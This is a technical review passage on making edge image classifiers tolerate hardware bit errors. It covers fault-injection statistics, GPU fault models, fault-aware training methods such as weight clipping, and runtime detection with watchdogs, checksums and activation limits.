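Another way to save runs is to measure how much an error changes the classifier's output, not only whether it changes the class. *Hardware Resilience Properties of Text-Guided Image Classifiers* (Wasim, Soboka and colleagues, 2023) uses the change in cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct class falls. This measure also registers errors that lower that probability without changing the predicted class, so the estimate settles after fewer injections. It suits comparisons between layers, but a developer who needs a failure rate must still count changed classes.

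Wasim and colleagues made 4,096 injections per layer and report a confidence interval below 0.23% at 99% confidence. For a single layer, the margin is that small only if about 0.3% or less of the injections are critical. If 10% were critical, the margin would be 1.2 percentage points.

### Error patterns and test images

A fault-injection campaign that corrupts weights samples both error patterns and test images. Running 50 patterns on 10,000 images produces 500,000 predictions, but these are not independent trials, because all 10,000 predictions for a pattern come from the same corrupted weights.

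Suppose the classifier mislabels 10% of images on average, and this figure varies between error patterns with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With 50 patterns, the choice of patterns contributes a standard error of 2/√50, or 0.28 points. With 1,000 images, the choice of images contributes √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or 0.95 points, which adding patterns does not reduce. Using 10,000 images lowers that to 0.3 points. If the aim is only to measure how much the errors reduce accuracy, using the same images with and without errors cancels most of the uncertainty from the choice of images.

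For faults that last one inference, each trial can combine a new fault with a new image. The trials are then independent, and the simple margin formula applies.

The images should resemble those the device will process. Faults easily change the predicted class of images with small margins, so a set with many such images exaggerates the damage. Most campaigns use the entire test set. In *DEAR-CNN*, Bellarmino, Bosio and colleagues treat image selection as a separate problem, because running every image for every fault takes a lot of computation.

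An average over patterns can also hide rare, severe failures. If 99 devices mislabel 5% of images and one mislabels 90%, the average is only 5.85%. A campaign of 50 random patterns has about a 40% chance of including a kind of pattern that affects one device in a hundred, so a report should give the worst results and the number of patterns as well as the mean. Even the worst of many random patterns is not the worst possible one, because most random flips do little harm and a few badly placed flips can do more than thousands of random ones. Random injection therefore helps estimate the effect of accidental errors but gives no guarantee against deliberately placed errors.

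### Is one flipped bit a realistic fault?

Most injection tools flip one bit per run by default. This simulates a particle strike on a stored weight reasonably well, but two studies suggest that it simulates faults in a GPU's logic poorly.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues ran YOLOv3, a network that finds and labels objects in images, on a Tesla V100 GPU in a neutron beam, which compresses many years of natural particle strikes into a few days. They then injected faults into the same network with a modified version of NVBitFI. An NVIDIA GPU runs its threads, the parallel strands of a program, in groups of 32 called warps. The threads in a warp share scheduling circuits, so one strike there can corrupt 32 results at once. The team injected 2,000 faults of each of these kinds:

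- one flipped bit in one result
- a random value in place of one result
- random values in every thread of a warp
- zeros in every thread of a warp

The mix of all four produced 8.66 times as many critical corruptions as single flips alone in 32-bit arithmetic, and 3.53 times as many in 16-bit. The mix also came close to the beam results, in which 27% of silent corruptions were critical in 32-bit arithmetic and 21% in 16-bit, so injecting only single flips would have badly underestimated the problem.

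Tests of matrix multiplication, which accounts for 70 to 86% of the operations in the networks tested, help explain the gap. A single injected bit flip always corrupted one number in the result. In the beam, most faults corrupted several numbers, sometimes a whole rectangular block. The V100 ran with ECC on, so the remaining errors came largely from unprotected logic, where one fault can spread to many results.

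The close match with the beam results is weaker evidence than it seems. The team took the warp-wide faults from earlier circuit simulations and injected equal numbers of all four kinds, without knowing how often real strikes cause each kind. They also injected faults only while the network processed video frames that had produced critical errors in the beam, and those frames may be unusually easy to disturb. The choice of frames affects the single-flip results too, so the factor of 8.66 is less doubtful than the match.

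Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, studied permanent faults in a simulated data-centre GPU, down to its individual logic gates. Each fault held one signal at 0 or 1 while the GPU ran one of 63 small programs, such as additions or matrix multiplications. The campaign took over three million hours of simulator time. About 25,000 runs ended in silent corruption, and about 28,000 ended in a hang or an error that the hardware detected. The silent cases contained some 600 million wrong values:

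| Wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.7% |
| Another ordinary number, with one or more flipped bits | 48.3% |
| Infinity or "not a number" | 1.0% |

Single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the second group, and so less than a fifth of all wrong values. Flips were most common in the lowest bits and rarest in the exponent. The wrong values appeared at regular intervals in memory, such as every 8th or 16th position, probably because groups of threads share circuits.

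Injecting random single bit flips therefore exaggerates the damage by hitting the exponent too often, but also understates it by corrupting too few values at once. Based on these results, the popular safeguard of checking only for infinity and "not a number" would miss 99% of the wrong values.

These percentages count wrong values rather than faults. A single fault in the control logic often corrupted 20 to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's two processor blocks, so a minority of faults may account for most of the wrong values. Zeros could be rarer in a real classifier. The simulation's output memory initially held zeros, which remained wherever a computation never ran, but a classifier that reuses its buffers would have old activations there. Results from the small programs also don't show how often such errors would change the predicted class.

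Neither study used an edge module. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested the Tesla K40 and V100, both server cards, and Tung and colleagues do not name the data-centre GPU they modelled. Jetson GPUs also group their threads into warps, so faults that hit a whole warp are plausible there, but we can't tell from these studies how common they are. Single-bit flips may be a better model for the CPU of a Raspberry Pi or Jetson. Tung and colleagues cite a study of data-centre CPUs in which 72 to 98% of corruptions were single-bit flips.

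For a Jetson, it makes sense to inject single flips and warp-wide faults in separate campaigns and report both results. If the classifier tolerates both kinds, their relative frequency matters little. If it fails only under warp-wide faults, the failure rate depends on how often the Jetson produces them, which software injection cannot measure.

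## Training a classifier to tolerate bit errors

Fault injection can also be part of training. Training a network to label examples correctly while some of its stored bits are wrong favours weights that are less sensitive to such errors. The finished classifier usually keeps its size and speed, so the device needs no extra hardware. This training is most useful at the high error rates of low-voltage memory. Common error-correcting codes can repair only one wrong bit per word, and Stutz and colleagues calculate that 13.5% of 64-bit words contain two or more at p = 1%.

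### Weight clipping

Weight clipping is the most effective change to training, and it does not involve flipping any bits. It keeps every weight between −w and w, where the developer chooses the limit w. After each update, the program sets any weight outside this range to the nearest end, and the other weights can compensate as training continues.

Scaling down all the weights leaves a classifier just as vulnerable to bit errors, because the quantisation range shrinks with the weights and a flip does the same damage relative to them. Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, and 8-bit weights. Ten weights are 1.0 and the rest are 0, so the score is 10. At p = 1%, the variance formula for 8-bit integers gives the score a standard deviation of 3.7, because flips also hit the 990 zeros. Dividing every weight by ten lowers the score to 1 and the standard deviation to 0.37.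 The score is still 2.7 standard deviations from zero, so the class changes just as often.

If no weight may exceed 0.1 but training still requires a score of 10, the classifier needs a hundred weights of 0.1 instead of ten weights of 1.0. The standard deviation stays at 0.37, so the score is 27 standard deviations from zero.

In a real network, cross-entropy, the usual training loss, pushes the scores up. It keeps falling as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, and a high probability requires a large gap between the class scores. Stutz and colleagues found that clipped networks reached nearly the same confidence as unclipped ones, but with fewer weights at zero and more near the limit. The table shows their 8-bit results on CIFAR-10, all obtained with the robust quantisation scheme (separate ranges per layer, unsigned integers and proper rounding). Confidence is the average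 probability of the predicted class.

| Weight limit | Error without flips | Error at p = 1% | Confidence without flips | Confidence at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 32.1% | 97.4% | 78.4% |
| 0.15 | 4.4% | 13.1% | 96.9% | 88.4% |
| 0.05 | 5.4% | 7.2% | 95.9% | 94.7% |
| 0.025 | 7.1% | 8.2% | 84.7% | 83.3% |
| 0.15, with label smoothing | 4.7% | 29.4% | 88.2% | 47.6% |

A limit of 0.15 more than halves the error at p = 1% and barely raises it when no bits flip. At 0.025, the network can no longer reach high confidence, and its accuracy without bit flips falls.

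The last row tests the explanation by adding label smoothing, which lowers the training target for the correct class from 100% to 90% and divides the other 10% equally among the nine wrong classes. The loss is then lowest when the correct class's score exceeds each of the others by ln 81, or about 4.4, and a wider gap increases it. With the same weight limit, smoothing raised the robust test error from 13.1% to 29.4%, nearly as high as without clipping. Clipping therefore seems to work only when training also pushes the scores far apart. The test can't separate the effect of spreading evidence over many weights from the effect of the gap's size, because a smaller gap is easier to overturn however the weights are distributed. The changed weight distributions are more direct evidence of spreading.

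A single weight limit restrains some layers much more than others. The first convolutional layer and the last layer usually have the largest weights, so a limit that constrains them may not affect the other layers. Per-layer clipping sets each layer's limit in proportion to its largest weight in an unclipped network. A layer whose largest weight is half the network's maximum gets half the full limit, and no layer gets less than a fifth of it. At p = 1%, per-layer clipping gave an error of 7.0%, compared with 8.9% for a single limit of 0.1. The two methods had about the same error without bit flips.

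The normalisation layer, which rescales activations to a standard range, also affects the error rate. With a limit of 0.1, the error at p = 1% was 8.9% with group normalisation and 18.3% with batch normalisation. Group normalisation calculates the scale from the current input, while batch normalisation uses averages from training. A likely reason is that those averages no longer fit once flips have shifted the activations.

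### Random bit error training

Random bit error training adds flips to this procedure. Each training step works as follows:

1. Clip the weights to the chosen limit.
2. Quantise them to integers, then convert the integers back into weights.
3. Run a batch of training examples with these weights and calculate the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each weight.
4. Flip each bit of the integers with probability p, using new random numbers every time, and calculate a second gradient with the corrupted weights.
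5. Add the two gradients and use the sum to update the full-precision, uncorrupted weights.

The pass without flips helps preserve accuracy when there are no bit errors. The flips do not accumulate, because they are never applied to the weights that training updates. The second pass roughly doubles the computation.

Bit flips at the start of training can prevent the network from learning anything, so on CIFAR-10 they begin only once the loss has fallen below 1.75. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so by then the network is doing better than guessing.

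The table compares four 8-bit networks. The last one trained with flips at p = 1%.

| Training | No flips | p = 0.5% | p = 1% | p = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust quantisation only | 4.3% | 11.3% | 32.1% | 68.7% |
| With a single weight limit | 4.8% | 7.0% | 8.9% | 12.2% |
| With per-layer limits | 5.0% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 8.1% |
| With per-layer limits and flips | 4.6% | 5.6% | 6.4% | 7.0% |

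Per-layer clipping accounts for about 25 of the 25.7 points gained at p = 1%. Training with bit flips adds only 0.7 points at p = 1% and 1.1 points at p = 1.5%, and chance variation between training runs could explain part of these small gains. Training with flips but no weight limit worked less well than clipping alone, as it produced more very large weights and preserved the class scores slightly less well.

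At 4 bits, training with both per-layer limits and bit flips gave a test error of 4.8% without flips and 6.7% at p = 1%, almost as good as at 8 bits. For networks quantised only after training, Stutz and colleagues replace the flips used in training with random changes to a small share of the weights.

Long number formats make training with injected faults harder. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) injected faults while training MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier. Faults in its 32-bit parts could be so large that they destabilised the quantisation step, which adapts during training. The study therefore assumed that hardware protects those parts, so a developer who relies on its results has to provide that protection.

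### Training for one chip or for any chip

The first such methods trained a network for one particular memory. In MATIC, Kim and colleagues mapped the failing SRAM cells of a chip and trained the network with those faults in place. In EDEN, Koppula and colleagues trained the network with bit errors modeled on measurements of a DRAM, and stored the data most sensitive to errors in the more reliable parts of that DRAM. Such training can require a new error map for every chip, memory array and voltage.

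Stutz and colleagues trained a network with a single fixed error pattern at p = 2.5%, then tested it on other patterns to find out how strongly it depended on the one used in training.

| Test | Error |
|---|---|
| The training pattern, p = 2.5% | 7.4% |
| The same pattern with fewer errors, p = 1% | 8.5% |
| Random patterns, p = 1% | 12.1% |
| Random patterns, p = 2.5% | 61.6% |

The second row shows the same chip simulated at a higher voltage. The network did worse even though it had fewer wrong bits, all of which had also been wrong during training. Without clipping, the error rose more, from 7.9% to 14.1%. Training had adjusted the other weights to compensate for every fault in the pattern, so the network was disturbed when some of the wrong bits became correct again. A change in temperature could presumably cause the same problem.

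Training with random bit flips helps a network tolerate the error patterns of chips it was not trained on. A network trained with per-layer clipping and flips at p = 2% had an error of 7.6% on the measured pattern of chip 1, at a bit error rate of about 2.75%. On chip 2, where bit errors line up along columns, its error was 7.3% at a bit error rate of about 1.08%. The single-limit network described earlier had errors of 9.4% and 9.0% on the same patterns. The specialised network had an error of 7.4% on the pattern it was trained on, close to the 7.6% on chip 1, so knowing the pattern in advance brought little benefit. These tests injected the chips' error maps in software, with the weights at several positions in the memory, and did not run the classifier on the chips.

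Stutz and colleagues estimate that lowering the voltage would cut the energy of SRAM accesses by about 20% at 8 bits, with a loss of less than 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, and by about 30% at 4 bits, with a loss of less than 2 points. These savings are relative to the same memory at its minimum error-free voltage. The saving for a whole board would be smaller because the estimates cover only SRAM accesses. At the rated voltage, the network without clipping has a slightly lower error rate than the network with clipping (4.3% compared with 4.6%).

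An error map is more useful when bits are permanently stuck. If one bit of a 4-bit weight is stuck, eight of its sixteen values remain available, and the software can choose the one nearest the intended value. *Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training* (2025) combines this method with a fault-aware penalty in the training loss. On CIFAR-10, the image classifier VGG-13 tolerated up to 20% faulty bits at 4 bits per weight and 30% at 3 bits. A 4-bit ResNet-18 tolerated up to 20% on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset. At that rate, 59% of 4-bit weights contain at least one faulty bit if the faults are independent. These figures are not comparable with tolerance of 1% random flips, because choosing the nearest available value requires knowing which bits are stuck.

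### Inputs, activations and harder tasks

Training on bit flips in the weights does little to protect the input image or the activations, which may be stored in the same memory. The next table shows results for 8-bit CIFAR-10 networks with per-layer clipping. Each of the three right-hand columns gives the error when bits flip in one kind of data.

| Flips during training | No flips | Weights, p = 1% | Inputs, p = 0.5% | Activations, p = 0.5% |
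|---|---|---|---|---|
| In weights | 4.6% | 6.4% | 22.4% | 19.8% |
| In weights and inputs | 5.5% | 7.5% | 9.1% | 25.8% |
| In activations | 5.4% | 8.0% | 21.9% | 10.2% |
| In all three | 9.2% | 11.1% | 13.8% | 13.5% |

Training on flips in weights, inputs and activations together doubles the error measured without flips, from 4.6% to 9.2%. Stutz and colleagues attribute this mainly to the activation flips, which occur after every block of layers. As a compromise, they suggest training on weight and input flips only, which they say still gives activations some protection. Their figures do not support that claim, since activation flips harmed the network trained this way more than the one trained on weight flips alone.

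At p = 0.1%, bit errors in the input raised the error of the weight-trained network from 4.6% to 11.3%. A CIFAR-10 image has 24,576 bits, so about 25 of them flip at this rate, including about three top bits that each change a colour value by half its range. A chip could keep inputs and activations in a separate memory at a higher voltage, but this would complicate the design.

The gains also shrink on harder tasks. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes, and ordinary networks already misclassify more than a third of them. With the usual quantisation, a bit error rate of 0.001% added more than 7 points to the error. Clipping reduced accuracy only slightly, but training with flips at p = 1% raised the error measured without flips from 37.4% to 42.3%, and the advantage over clipping alone became smaller. Part of the problem may be that the flips began once the loss fell below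 6, although giving all 200 classes equal probability already produces a loss of 5.3. The network therefore had practically no time to learn without flips, and a lower threshold might have worked better.

### Flattening the loss

Another approach is to look for weights where changing any one of them barely changes the loss. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025) penalize the Hessian's trace, the sum of its eigenvalues, which measures total curvature.

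Calculating the whole Hessian H would take too long, so the program draws a random vector v of +1s and −1s and calculates vᵀHv, whose average over many such vectors equals the trace. To keep training stable, the method uses only the 50 largest eigenvalues and applies the penalty only when the curvature exceeds its earlier level.

The team called a weight erratic if flipping one of its bits could reduce accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. They flipped each bit in turn in a handwritten-digit classifier with 21,840 FP32 weights. The penalty reduced the share of erratic weights from 48.3% to 38.8%, while accuracy stayed at 98.7%. Three earlier methods that limit curvature left the share between 47.0% and 48.6%.

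The improvement is modest, probably because of the number format. Curvature describes the effect of small changes, but exponent flips in FP32 cause enormous ones. Changes that large are impossible with 8-bit integers, so the experiment is weak evidence about networks that already use them. It also used no physical faults.

In *LEAN*, Rahaman and Bhunia (2026) designed a penalty for 8-bit weights. When a bit flip changes a weight only slightly, the effect on the loss is roughly the weight's gradient times the distance the flip moves it. Flipping a weight's sign bit moves it 128 quantisation steps, the same distance for every weight in a layer. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the most sensitive 1% of weights accounted for about 20% of the estimated damage from such flips.

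LEAN therefore has two penalties. The range penalty applies to the largest 1% of weights in each layer, which determine the size of the quantisation step. The gradient penalty lowers the gradients of the most sensitive weights. Ten further passes through the training data take about nine minutes for this network on a workstation GPU. The team checked the estimates by flipping sign bits one at a time in the 8-bit model and measuring the loss.

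| Penalty | Accuracy | Weights above the original top-1% sensitivity | Loss added per flip, worst 100 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 1.00% | 0.031 |
| Gradient | 94.5% | 0.87% | 0.030 |
| Gradient, ten times stronger | 94.1% | 0.35% | 0.031 |
| Range | 95.1% | 0.13% | 0.012 |
| Both | 94.9% | 0.11% | 0.009 |

Most of the improvement comes from the range penalty. Like weight clipping, it shrinks the outliers, which makes each flip smaller relative to the ordinary weights. The strong gradient penalty cut the number of weights that looked sensitive by almost two thirds, but real flips did as much damage as before. This suggests that indirect measures of robustness can be misleading.

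### Deliberately placed flips

Most of LEAN's other tests use an attack that tries flipping the most promising bits, keeps the most harmful flip and repeats. This is much harsher than random error. Every network in the comparison, including LEAN's, fell to chance accuracy within 100 flips. Their accuracy differed only when an error-correcting code also protected the most sensitive 1% of weights. With this protection, accuracy after 200 flips was 95% with LEAN, 31% with Hessian-aware training and 26% with ordinary training. After 500 flips, LEAN reached 94% in two of three training runs but fell to chance in the third.

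Rahaman and Bhunia assumed that the error-correcting code fixes every flip in the weights it covers, and did not simulate the code. They also trained the competing methods on LEAN's short schedule instead of their original ones, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

The study tested random flips at only one rate, 6%, in the weights the code did not cover. LEAN reached 94.1% accuracy with the code covering 5.3% of the weights, and the ordinary network reached 88.0% with the code covering 20%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the result depends on which layers the errors hit.

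Training on random bit flips gives some protection against flips chosen by an attacker. Stutz and colleagues let an attacker flip 320 of the 44 million bits in their CIFAR-10 classifier. The worst test error was 91.2% without clipping, 60.8% with clipping, and 33.9% with both clipping and training on random flips. Training on attacker-chosen flips lowered it to 26.2%. With 640 attacker-chosen flips, however, every network misclassified more than three quarters of the images.

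### Faults in a GPU's logic

A particle strike on a GPU's logic can corrupt many results at once, so flipping weights models it poorly. Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training*, trained networks to tolerate these larger faults by multiplying a block of values in the output of a randomly chosen convolutional layer by a random factor. They did this for 75% of the images, because doing it for all of them prevented convergence, and they increased the size of the errors as training progressed. Corrupting only single values had no benefit.

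They also changed the network, a ResNet44 for small photographs. ReLU6, an activation function that cuts off values above 6, replaced ReLU. The activation function moved ahead of the normalisation layer, so that it limits errors before they can distort the averages. A filter removed "not a number" values. With corrupted layer outputs on CIFAR-10, the average loss of accuracy fell in stages, before the team added the filter:

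| Network | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Original | 18.2 points |
| With ReLU6 | 10.6 points |
| With ReLU6 and fault training | 9.4 points |
| With ReLU6 and the new layer order | 7.7 points |
| With all three | 5.9 points |

Most of the gain came from the network's design. Fault training added 1.3 points with the old layer order and 1.8 with the new one.

The team then tested the complete version with NVBitFI, which alters the results of GPU instructions. The share of critical faults fell from 10.65% to 0.10%, a factor of about 100. But 0.10% of 2,000 injections is only two critical faults, so the true share could be as high as 0.36%, which would make the reduction a factor of about 30.

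Of the recent training methods covered here, this is the only one tested on physically disturbed hardware. In a neutron beam, critical errors became 3.5 times rarer on a Quadro P2000 and 2.7 times rarer on an RTX A2000 with ECC on, but only 1.2 times rarer on the A2000 with ECC off. The smaller benefit is likely because neutrons also strike circuits that NVBitFI cannot reach. Both cards are workstation GPUs, so the factors may differ on a Jetson.

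The changes also lowered accuracy without faults from 92.2% to 91.3%, so they make the most sense where radiation is intense or where a wrong answer caused by a fault is especially dangerous.

### Model size, pruning and noisy inputs

A larger model can be easier to protect than a small one. In *Reliable edge machine learning hardware for scientific applications*, Baldi, Campos and colleagues studied a network that compresses detector data at the Large Hadron Collider. The chip works in intense radiation and has about 2,000 weights of 6 bits each. It finishes each inference in one clock cycle and stores activations no longer than that, so only the weights are vulnerable.

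The team, led from the physics laboratory Fermilab, measured the effect of flipping individual weight bits in several versions of the network. Flipping any bit worsened the result in a small, less accurate version, but only 6% of the bits had this effect in a large, more accurate one. Keeping three copies of every weight bit adds 200% to the weight memory, while tripling only the sensitive 6% adds 12%. The large version with its sensitive bits tripled therefore needs less weight memory than the small version with every bit tripled, provided it has less than about 2.7 times as many weight bits. The large version's arithmetic circuits would still take up more space.

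Sensor noise is a separate problem because it changes the input while the stored weights stay correct. Baldi and colleagues added 5% noise to the inputs and found that versions with fewer bits per weight tended to have a flatter loss and handle the noise better, although the loss became very jagged at 2 bits. They then trained with Jacobian regularisation, which penalises outputs that respond strongly to small changes in the inputs. They caution that the link between a flat loss and robustness still needs explaining, and that flatness may not be the cause.

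Training a network to handle difficult inputs can make it more vulnerable to faults. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) trained a small digit classifier on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to cause mistakes. They then set random weights to zero in software to imitate cells stuck at 0. When more than about 20% of the weights were faulty, this network lost accuracy noticeably faster than an ordinary one.

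Pruning, which removes the smallest weights before retraining, had no consistent effect. When faults set 40% of the remaining weights to zero, average accuracy was 70% without pruning, 94% after pruning 40% of the weights and 72% after pruning 80%. The standard deviation across five runs was 31 points in the unpruned network, so these averages are weak evidence for a best level of pruning. A 40% fault rate also destroys far fewer weights in a heavily pruned network, only 8% of the original number after 80% pruning.

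### Training a network so that it can be repaired

Training can also arrange the weights so that the device can rebuild damaged ones from their neighbours. In *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, Ma and Bloom (2026) add a penalty that makes each row of weights follow a smooth pattern. In most layers, a sum of 32 fixed cosine waves then reproduces nearly the whole row. The activations follow such patterns too.

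When the device runs, it fits the waves to a row of weights and looks for values far from the fit. It then refits the waves, giving those values less influence, and replaces them with values from the new fit. The waves come from a formula, so the device doesn't need to store a second copy of the weights.

The training roughly imitates hardware faults by blanking out a quarter of the inputs or weight columns, or by reversing the signs of 15% of the columns. Replacing these errors with realistic bit flips changed the average result by only 3.3%, which suggests that the exact form of the training errors matters little for this method.

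The tests simulated bursts of flips in 8-bit networks for six regression tasks, such as predicting house prices. The repaired network tolerated about twice as many wrong bits as an unprotected one before its prediction error rose by 5%. An error-correcting code that fixes one bit per word let the network tolerate 1.6 times as many. For a 50% rise in error, the factor was 2.0 for the repair but only 1.1 for the code, because by then the bursts had caused more errors than the code could correct. When single flips are more common than the study assumed, the code does better than the repair.

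Turning on the repair reduced excess error by an average of 23% in networks that already had the special training. The whole method improved on fault training without the smooth patterns by only 14%, and showed no improvement on one of the six tasks. It also raised error in the absence of faults by a median of 0.3%, and by 12% on the worst task.

The repair also takes computing time. Repairing the weights once every 256 inferences takes about 2.5 times the usual number of multiplications for single inputs. Repairing them at every inference would take about 130 times as many. Ma and Bloom did not test repeated repairs, physical faults or classifiers. A classifier needs only the right order of scores, not their exact values, so it may gain less from precise repair.

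## Detecting and containing errors while the device runs

Even a classifier trained to tolerate bit errors can hang or lose its weights to a larger fault, so the device also needs ways to detect errors or limit their effects while it runs. The protections with the least overhead use a timer and a few extra inferences, and those with the most repeat the whole computation. Detecting an error helps only if the program can respond, for example by reloading the model, running the input again or withholding the answer.

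### Watchdogs and reference images

A watchdog is a timer that restarts the device when it stops responding. Its time limit should be slightly longer than the slowest normal inference. Kučerák and colleagues cleared every hang in their pulse tests on the Neural Compute Stick 2 by cutting the USB power and reloading the model. A watchdog uses almost no computing time, but it can't detect a wrong answer that arrives on time.

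The program can detect errors by classifying a few reference images at regular intervals and comparing the outputs with those the developer stored from the fault-free classifier. If an output differs, the program reloads the model. Kučerák and colleagues recommend this check for the stick, where one pulse could make accuracy collapse until the next reload. Reloading restored normal accuracy in every case they observed.

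Checking the classifier on reference images works best against severe faults. If a fault changes the class of 95% of images, a single random reference image has a 95% chance of revealing it. If a fault changes only 1%, 50 images have a 39% chance of revealing it, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 images. Comparing the raw scores catches more faults than comparing only the classes.

Running one reference image after every 100 ordinary inputs adds 1% to the computing time, but the device can give up to 100 wrong answers before the next check. These checks also miss one-off faults whose effects are gone by the time the reference image runs.

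A detector that examines every output avoids that delay. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) adds a small network that uses the relations between a classifier's classes to spot misclassifications caused by wrong weights, without changing the classifier. The detector recognised single errors with over 90% accuracy across five combinations of classifier and dataset.

That accuracy could still mean many false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of corrupt answers and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If one answer in a million is corrupt, the detector raises about 100,000 false alarms for every corrupt answer. An alarm should therefore trigger a second check, such as a reference image, before the program reloads anything.

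### Weight checksums and periodic reloads

A weight checksum is a short number calculated from all the bits of the stored weights. The program saves it while the weights are still correct, then recalculates it later and compares the two. CRC-32, a common 32-bit checksum, changes whenever a single bit flips, and random corruption leaves it unchanged only about once in four billion cases. It takes up four bytes, but each check reads every weight. With one checksum per layer, the program can check layers at different times and reload only the damaged one.

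A weight checksum can reveal an error that does not affect any of the reference images. It does not detect wrong activations or faulty arithmetic, and it works only if the program can read the copy of the weights the device is using. OpenVINO, Intel's software for running models, has no function for reading weights back from the Neural Compute Stick 2. A checksum of the host computer's copy would not reveal an error inside the stick.

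The program can also reload the weights at fixed intervals without checking them. Garrett (2024), in *Resilient TensorFlow*, tested Edge TPUs under neutron radiation and found that reloading the weights counters persistent faults in the chip's memory.

Reloading the model after every inference can more than quadruple the total inference time on an Edge TPU. If a reload takes as long as 3.4 inferences, the total becomes 4.4 times as long, but reloading after every 100 inferences adds only 3.4%. Reloading only when the model gives the wrong output for a reference image adds even less time. A model too large for the Edge TPU's memory already reloads some of its layers during every inference, so only the layers that stay on the chip need a separate reload.

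### Limits on activations

Activation limiting replaces values outside a layer's normal range. Ranger, which Chen, Li and Pattabiraman introduced in 2021, records the smallest and largest activations on a sample of the training data. During inference, it replaces any value outside these limits with the nearest limit. FT-ClipAct, a slightly earlier method, sets values above its limit to zero.

Suppose a layer's activations normally lie between 0 and 6, and the next layer multiplies one of them by 0.1. A flip in the top exponent bit changes that activation from 0.5 to 1.7 × 10³⁸. Capping activations at 6 reduces the error to 5.5, so the next layer's sum is off by 0.55. But a flip in the lowest exponent bit changes 0.5 to 1.0, which is within the normal range, so the cap doesn't correct it. The cap also misses values that wrongly become zero, which made up about half of the wrong values in the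 GPU simulations by Tung and colleagues. An extra limit can help little with 8-bit activations, because their range is already fixed.

Tests that flip single bits in FP32 weights favour activation limits, because exponent flips cause most of the damage. Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs*, examined whether such results also hold for a fault pattern closer to that of a damaged GPU. They compared five methods on five small image classifiers suited to edge devices:

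- Ranger limits activations without retraining.
- Adaptive Clipper builds limits into the activation functions and retrains the network.
- Swap ReLU6 caps activations at 6 before the normalisation layer instead of after it.
- The median filter replaces each value with the median of three neighbouring values.
- Triplication calculates every neuron three times and takes the majority result.

The team first flipped single weight bits, making 17,630 to 112,760 injections per network. They then simulated damaged multipliers. A GPU divides a large matrix multiplication into tiles, so a damaged multiplier can corrupt several values in the same tile. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the relative loss of accuracy at the highest rate of tile errors.

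| Protection | Accuracy without faults | Critical weight flips | Accuracy lost to tile errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 9.9% | 18.9% |
| Ranger | 85.7% | 8.7% | 9.8% |
| Adaptive Clipper | 82.6% | 8.9% | 11.3% |
| Swap ReLU6 | 77.0% | 3.5% | 8.4% |
| Median filter | 76.0% | 1.1% | 26.8% |

The median filter was the best of these methods against weight flips but the worst against tile errors, where it did more harm than good. Swap ReLU6 lost the smallest share of its accuracy to tile errors, but its starting accuracy was so much lower that it averaged only 71%, compared with 80.4% for Ranger.

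The ranking of the methods also depended on the measure. Ranger barely reduced the number of critical weight flips, but it made the worst ones less harmful. After a flip in the top exponent bit, accuracy was 65.5% with Ranger and 53.0% without protection. Swap ReLU6 reduced the number of critical flips but increased the damage from flips in that bit.

Results also varied between networks. MobileNetV2 already caps its activations at 6, so Ranger and Adaptive Clipper hardly changed its share of critical weight flips. On MnasNet, another compact network, Ranger lowered accuracy by up to one point under tile errors. The median filter did not reach acceptable accuracy on three of the five networks, even without faults.

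Esposito and colleagues estimate from operation counts that Ranger adds at most 7.5% to inference time and Adaptive Clipper at most 3.5%. The real delay on a Jetson could differ. The tile pattern came from more detailed GPU experiments, but the team injected it in PyTorch on data-centre computers, and every network used FP32. The severity of the tile errors is also unclear, because the paper gives a maximum error rate of 16% while its stated settings imply 0.16%.

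For an FP32 classifier, Ranger is still a sensible first choice because it needs no retraining and did not reduce fault-free accuracy on any of the five networks. A developer should test it with both fault patterns before relying on it.

### Checksums inside matrix multiplication

GPUs calculate most of a network's layers as matrix products. One matrix, A, holds the layer's inputs, and the other, B, holds its weights. A matrix checksum predicts the sums of the product's rows and columns from A and B alone.

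Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product, C, has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

1. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these sums predicts the row sums of C: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.
2. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying these sums by B predicts the column sums of C: 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72.
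3. The program adds up the actual rows and columns of C and compares them with the predictions.

If a fault changes the 43 to 47, the comparison looks like this:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Actual sum | Predicted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 47 | 50 | 97 | 93 |
| Actual sum | 66 | 72 | | |
| Predicted sum | 62 | 72 | | |

Row 2 and column 1 are both too high by 4, so the wrong entry is where they cross. Subtracting 4 restores the correct value, 43.

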